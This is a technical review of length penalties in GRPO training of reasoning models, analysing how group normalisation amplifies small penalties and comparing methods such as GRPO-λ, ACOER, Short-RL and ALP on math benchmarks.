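*DLER* attributed part of the accuracy that models lose under a hard length limit to GRPO's group normalisation. The same normalisation causes a different problem with a graded penalty, which deducts a little for every extra token. When all the responses to a prompt are correct, their rewards differ only because of the penalty. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, so even small differences in the penalty can produce large advantages.

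### Small penalties, full-sized advantages

Suppose a model solves a problem four times, in 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the recipe deducts 0.01 from the reward for each thousand tokens after the first. The rewards have a mean of 0.985 and a standard deviation of about 0.011.

| Length | Penalty | GRPO advantage | Penalty times ten | GRPO advantage | Small penalty, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
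| 1,000 | 0 | +1.34 | 0 | +1.34 | +0.015 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | +0.45 | 0.1 | +0.45 | +0.005 |
| 3,000 | 0.02 | −0.45 | 0.2 | −0.45 | −0.005 |
| 4,000 | 0.03 | −1.34 | 0.3 | −1.34 | −0.015 |

In a group with two right answers, two wrong answers and no length penalty, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has −1. Training discourages the 4,000-token answer above more strongly than it would discourage a wrong answer in this unpenalised group, even though the 4,000-token answer is right.

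With a price of $\alpha$ per token, each right answer earns $1 - \alpha|y_i|$, and the price cancels:

$$A_i = -\,\frac{|y_i| - \text{mean}(|y|)}{\text{std}(|y|)}$$

The scale of the differences cancels too. Four right answers of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 tokens would get the same four advantages. (Software often adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation fails for extremely small penalties.)

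Unlike in groups where every answer is right, the size of the penalty matters in groups that mix right and wrong answers. If the two shorter answers are right and the two longer ones wrong, the advantages are +1.01, +0.99, −0.99 and −1.01. The two right answers differ in length by a thousand tokens, and their advantages differ by 0.02, compared with 0.89 when all four answers were right. A penalty ten times as large would raise the 0.02 to 0.17.

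If all four answers are wrong and the recipe applies the length penalty to wrong answers too, the rewards are 0, −0.01, −0.02 and −0.03. The advantages are the same as for four right answers, so the shortest wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.34 and training makes it more likely. Without the penalty, this group's rewards would have no effect on the model.

Groups in which every response has the same outcome become common as a model improves. If the model solves a problem 70 percent of the time, all 16 responses are right in only 0.3 percent of groups. That share rises to 44 percent at a 95 percent solve rate and 85 percent at a 99 percent solve rate.

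### Removing the division, or dropping the groups

Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it gives the advantages in the table's last column. A right answer in an evenly mixed group gets about +0.5, over thirty times the advantage of the shortest answer in the all-right group. Making the penalty ten times larger also makes its effect ten times larger. Batch-wise normalisation should also preserve most of the difference between the two groups, because it divides every group by the same number.

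Without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, a length penalty also has a point at which it stops shortening responses. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) describes training with a fixed penalty as maximising accuracy minus a weight times length. At the optimum, the accuracy gained from one more token equals the penalty for it. With a weight of 0.01 per thousand tokens, the model should stop shortening once cutting another thousand would lose a percentage point of accuracy. The paper argues that any fixed weight leaves responses shorter than the most accurate length. A small weight limits the lost accuracy, but GRPO removes this limit in groups where every response is correct, because dividing by the standard deviation makes a small weight favour shorter responses as strongly as a large one.

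Group normalisation counteracts excessive shortening on the training problems themselves. If shortening makes one of 16 responses wrong, the group contains both correct and incorrect responses, the wrong one gets an advantage of −3.87, and length has almost no effect. The danger is greater on harder problems, if the model carries over the brevity it learned on easy ones.

DAPO's dynamic sampling avoids the amplification by dropping groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. This also removes any pressure to be brief on problems that the model always solves.

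### Collapse with a penalty on right answers only

Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, observed a collapse while training Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a length penalty. Wrong answers earned 0 whatever their length. A right answer earned

$$1 - 0.2\,\sigma(z_i)$$

where $z_i$ is the distance of its length from the mean of the group's right answers, in standard deviations, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A right answer of average length earned 0.90, and one that was a standard deviation shorter earned about 0.95.

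Accuracy began to decline after 40 steps. To address this, GRPO-λ ranks the groups in each batch by their share of correct answers and applies the length penalty only to the top 20 percent. The other groups receive plain rewards of 0 or 1. The averages below cover five benchmarks in mathematics and science.

| Training | Average accuracy | Tokens, relative to the start | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
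|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 100% | 74.1% | 15,326 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 82.3% | 98% | 72.7% | 15,154 |
| Penalty on every group, earlier checkpoint | 81.9% | 55% | 71.9% | 9,266 |
| Penalty on every group, same steps as GRPO-λ | 68.5% | 10% | 32.1% | 2,037 |
| GRPO-λ | 83.4% | 53% | 74.4% | 8,714 |

The collapsed model still solved 94.6 percent of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, using 250 tokens on average. It lost accuracy mainly on harder problems, as would be expected if it had learned to be brief on easy problems and then did the same on hard ones.

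Amplification in all-right groups probably didn't start the collapse, though. Dai and colleagues trained on problems that the model had solved between two and six times in eight attempts. Even at six in eight, only about 1 percent of groups of 16 would be entirely right at the start. Another possible explanation is that the reward compares each right answer with the others in its group. Halving every answer's length therefore changes no rewards, and a right answer still gets a higher reward for being shorter than the others, however short they have all become.

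GRPO-λ applies the length penalty to the groups with the most correct answers, which are the groups where GRPO amplifies it most. Training still stayed stable for 100 steps, so the share of groups penalised seems to matter more than how strongly each one is penalised. GRPO-λ beat the earlier checkpoint in the table by only 1.5 points at nearly the same length, so stopping in time would have kept most of the benefit.

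### ACOER's two accounts of collapse

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways in which a length penalty can make GRPO collapse. Penalising wrong answers for length pushes the model slightly but constantly toward short wrong answers in groups that mix right and wrong ones. When every answer in the group is wrong, dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies this push. Rewarding short right answers can also cause collapse, by shortening them until the model no longer reasons enough.

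Qwen3-1.7B was trained for 1,200 steps with a bonus of up to 0.3 for short correct answers. The weight of a length term on wrong answers varied between runs. Each cell in the table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, and the average number of tokens. The starting model scored 88.8 percent and averaged 5,553 tokens.

| Step | Weight 0, first run | Weight 0, second run | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.10 |
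|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

All three runs with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight 30 times smaller than the bonus. Lee and colleagues conclude that any continuous length signal on wrong answers makes collapse likely. Across their experiments, all eight such cases collapsed, compared with one in six for rewards with no such signal or with a simple threshold.

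The theory behind this conclusion overstates the amplification. It claims that advantages grow without limit as the lengths in a group converge, but its own equation for a group of two gives advantages of exactly +1 and −1. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed 3.87. What grows without limit is the advantage per token of difference. In the simple stopping model from earlier, with a constant length divisor, a group whose rewards differ only by length pushes toward stopping by

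$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\big(1 - q|y_i|\big) = q\,G\,\text{std}(|y|)$$

where $q$ is the probability of stopping at each position. The penalty's weight doesn't appear, as expected, but the push gets weaker as lengths converge.

The paper also gives inconsistent formulas for penalising wrong answers. The derivation penalises long ones, but the reward listed for the experiments subtracts the weight times $1 - |y|/8192$, which penalises short ones most. At a weight of 0.10, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.088 and one of 7,000 tokens loses 0.015. If Lee and colleagues used this reward, the length term encouraged longer wrong answers and can't have caused the collapse they describe. The run with the largest weight collapsed last, which fits this reading. If the formula is a misprint, a stronger penalty apparently delayed the collapse, which is hard to explain except by chance.

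The same doubt applies to their count. GRPO-LEAD, one of the published rewards they tested, also collapsed, even though it gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, according to their own list of formulas.

The evidence better supports over-compression of right answers as an explanation. The second run without a length term on wrong answers collapsed, so the bonus alone was enough to cause the collapse. The first run counts as stable only on MATH-500. Its accuracy fell from 30 to 10 percent on AIME 2025 and from 55.3 to 33.2 percent on OlympiadBench.

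An experiment by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, supports the same conclusion. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a reward of 1 for right answers of up to 4,000 tokens and 0 for everything else. When they removed all wrong answers from training, the reward only distinguished short right answers from long ones. Entropy exploded after about 400 steps and response length collapsed. Keeping the wrong answers prevented this, presumably because some of them were short and taught the model that a short answer isn't enough to earn the reward. The result also contradicts Lee and colleagues' claim that threshold rewards are immune to collapse.

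### How ACOER adjusts the bonus

Lee and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward (ACOER), applies a length term only to correct answers. It compares their length with a budget set at 85 percent of the recent average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The bonus starts with a weight of 0.02, which grows by 2 percent at a time while accuracy holds and shrinks by 5 percent when accuracy has dropped by more than two points over 100 steps.

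The bonus as published contains a logarithm that is undefined for correct answers more than about 2 percent longer than the running average, so the software must limit it somehow. A more serious problem is that group normalisation cancels the bonus weight when every answer in a group is correct. Lowering the weight after accuracy drops therefore reduces the pressure from the bonus only in groups that mix correct and incorrect answers.

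| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO, accuracy reward only | Fixed bonus, first run | ACOER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 4,091 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 88.4% / 2,134 |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4% / 7,958 | 77.6% / 6,277 | 70.9% / 4,149 | 78.1% / 3,509 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% / 13,298 | 33.3% / 11,836 | 10.0% / 8,191 | 36.7% / 8,922 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3% / 9,579 | 56.2% / 7,982 | 33.2% / 4,767 | 55.3% / 5,177 |

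ACOER maintained its accuracy at response lengths where the fixed bonus had already lost much accuracy. The gain on AIME is two problems out of 30, each attempted once. On the hardest of MATH-500's five levels, accuracy fell from 78.4 to 74.6 percent. Lee and colleagues report only one ACOER run, which is weak evidence that it is stable, since the fixed bonus collapsed in one run but not in another.

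### Collapse without amplification

Some length penalties are too large. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes training Llama-3.2-1B using GRPO with a penalty of 0.005 per token on every answer. After 50 steps, the average answer on GSM8K had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9 to 35.6 percent. The average reward, computed from those figures, rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, so the size of the penalty is enough to explain the result without any amplification from group normalisation.

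Shortening responses can also stop helping as training continues. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) measured the correlation between length and correctness within groups under two penalty designs. Early in training, shorter responses were more often correct, so the length penalty and the accuracy reward both favoured them. The correlation later weakened, which means that a constant penalty removes redundant text first and useful reasoning later. That would explain why collapses often follow a period when training seems to be going well.

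*Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) instead emphasises a rapid loss of entropy. Once a model's responses to a prompt are nearly alike, it rarely samples the longer attempt that would have worked, so nothing in training corrects the shortening. These explanations are compatible with amplification, and the collapsed runs don't show how much each contributed.

### Short-RL: wait, then leave some slack

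In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025) begin with the length reward from Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI. This reward gives the shortest answer in a group +0.5, the longest −0.5 and the others something in between, but wrong answers can't receive a positive amount. When they used it from the start of training on logic puzzles, responses quickly became very short and accuracy became unstable or fell.

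Short-RL adds three conditions to the length reward. The reward applies only to correct answers. All correct answers within a set tolerance of the shortest correct one (200 tokens on the logic puzzles) get the same reward of +0.5. The length reward is also switched off whenever the batch's accuracy is more than five points below the best so far.

If four right answers have 500, 650, 900 and 1,300 tokens, the first two get +0.5, the third gets 0 and the fourth gets −0.5. If all four were between 500 and 700 tokens, they would earn equal rewards, and the division would have no difference to amplify. The tolerance therefore sets a point at which shortening stops increasing the reward. However, the cutoff is abrupt: the longest right answer gets +0.5 if it is 200 tokens longer than the shortest, but −0.5 if it is 201 tokens longer.

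Yuan and colleagues compared Short-RL with three other length rewards. "Kimi, afterwards" adds the Kimi reward in a second stage, after ordinary training. ThinkPrune penalises correct answers that exceed a length limit, and Efficient scales the reward according to length. For the mathematics runs, they followed the recipe of DeepScaleR, an open 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and averaged the results over five benchmarks.

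| Training | Logic accuracy | Tokens | Mathematics accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length reward | 79% | 2,632 | 47.2% | 3,072 |
| Kimi, afterwards | 82% | 763 | 46.8% | 1,678 |
| ThinkPrune | 76% | 793 | 45.8% | 1,621 |
| Efficient | 68% | 843 | 35.5% | 1,537 |
| Short-RL | 93% | 535 | 48.0% | 1,700 |

On logic puzzles, Short-RL was clearly best. On mathematics, it scored 1.2 points higher than the two-stage Kimi method because it solved two more AIME problems, with responses of about the same length. Its clearer advantage on mathematics was that training took less compute, because responses averaged 1,692 tokens over the course of training instead of 2,523. In two other mathematics recipes, it shortened final responses by about a fifth, while accuracy stayed level in one and rose by 1.7 points in the other.

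On the logic puzzles, restricting the length reward to correct answers alone prevented the worst of the collapse. Setting the tolerance to zero gave the shortest responses but lowered accuracy, while values from 100 to 300 tokens worked about equally well. Applying the length reward regardless of accuracy shortened responses further but could lower accuracy.

### ALP: charge more on easy problems

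Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), which Nohara and colleagues used as one of their length controls, comes from Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*. For a response of $|y|$ tokens, the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{correct}} - \beta\,|y|\,\max\!\big(p,\ 1/K\big)$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $p$ is the share of the prompt's $K$ responses that are right, and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. Because of the lower limit of $1/K$, even prompts that the model never solves carry a small charge.

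Xiang and colleagues set the penalty weight $\beta$ to $10^{-7}$, so the penalty for a 10,000-token response is at most 0.001. In a group where half the responses are correct, using 6,000 tokens instead of 2,000 changes the advantage by only 0.0004. Yet 100 steps of GRPO with this penalty roughly halved the length of DeepScaleR-1.5B's responses. If GRPO divided by the standard deviation as usual, nearly all of the pressure to shorten responses must have come from groups whose responses were all correct or all wrong.

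In those groups, the solve rate cancels along with $\beta$ because it is the same for every response. An all-wrong group then pushes toward brevity as strongly as an all-right one, although the formula gives it a penalty weight only one-sixteenth as large. ALP would still favour brevity on easy problems, since they produce the all-right groups, but scaling the penalty by solve rate would have almost no effect.

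A test of two penalty weights on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is consistent with this. On each of three benchmarks, a tenth of the weight still produced about 80 percent of the reduction in response length. On MATH-500, responses fell from 2,804 tokens to 1,063 with the smaller weight and to 679 with the larger. But both runs had a training cap of 4,096 tokens, which would shorten responses by itself, and Xiang and colleagues list no run with the cap and no penalty.

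After ALP training, the DeepScaleR model used 5.35 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, up from 2.41 times. The evaluation cut off every response at 4,096 tokens, which lowers the ratio for a model with long responses. The use of words that signal checking fell by two thirds, while overall length fell by half, so ALP changed how the model reasoned as well as how much it wrote.

### Acting only on all-right groups

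In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term length shift for a growth in length that starts on easy prompts, where models write more and more unnecessary reasoning during training. Group normalisation could help explain it. When the model always solves a prompt, plain 0/1 rewards give every response in the group zero advantage, so training on that prompt does not correct habits the model learns on harder ones.

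One remedy, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, suppresses only extremely long responses, and only in groups where every response is correct. It therefore doesn't penalise long attempts at hard problems or ordinary variation in length. Normalisation would still magnify any deduction for an outlier. If one response in a group of 16 lost even a tiny amount of reward and the others tied, its advantage would be −3.87 and theirs +0.26. But the pressure to shorten responses would end once none was unusually long for its group.

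Wu, Chen and colleagues report 78 percent fewer tokens on AIME 2024, with higher accuracy than the model had before training. They also added a KL term and a method for predicting which prompts to sample, so the truncation rule may not be the only cause of these results.

*Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Song and Zheng, 2025) also rewards brevity only when every response in the group is correct. The reward adds a coefficient times the unused share of the token budget. Because only this term varies within such a group, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the coefficient and leaves the length penalty fully amplified. In a short second training stage, a 7-billion-parameter model's responses shrank rapidly, while its average over five benchmarks rose from 55.3 to 56.1 percent. Amplification evidently need not cause a collapse, at least in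 a short stage that also includes a KL term and an entropy bonus.

### Comparing the savings

Most of these experiments use MATH-500. Short-RL averages its token counts over all five of its mathematics benchmarks and compares them with those of a model trained without a length reward. The other experiments use the model before training as the baseline.

| Method | Starting model or recipe | Accuracy | Tokens | Saving |
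|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO-λ | Qwen3-8B | 93.4% → 96.0% | 5,577 → 2,990 | 46% |
| ACOER | Qwen3-1.7B | 88.8% → 88.4% | 5,553 → 2,134 | 62% |
| Short-RL | DeepScaleR recipe | 81.4% → 80.6% | 3,072 → 1,700 | 45% |
| ALP | DeepScaleR-1.5B | 81% → 80% | 2,326 → 646 | 72% |
| ALP | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 72% → 81% | 2,804 → 862 | 69% |

ALP's large savings and its nine-point gain depend on the evaluation limit of 4,096 tokens. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 84 percent on MATH in *DLER*'s evaluation, which allowed up to 32K tokens. Much of ALP's gain may therefore come from fitting answers within the limit. Xiang and colleagues also compared ALP with ThinkPrune and other methods using published models, which differ in training data and number of training steps.

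Reinforcement learning can shorten responses without any length reward. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, GRPO with only an accuracy reward cut token use on MATH-500 by 26 percent, so ACOER's 62 percent reduction isn't all due to its bonus. Dai and colleagues' accuracy-only run saved only 2 percent, so GRPO-λ's saving is easier to attribute to its penalty.

Differences between training runs could also be larger than differences between methods. Lee and colleagues' two runs with the same fixed bonus ended at 84.4 and 59.6 percent on MATH-500, a wider gap than any accuracy change in the table.
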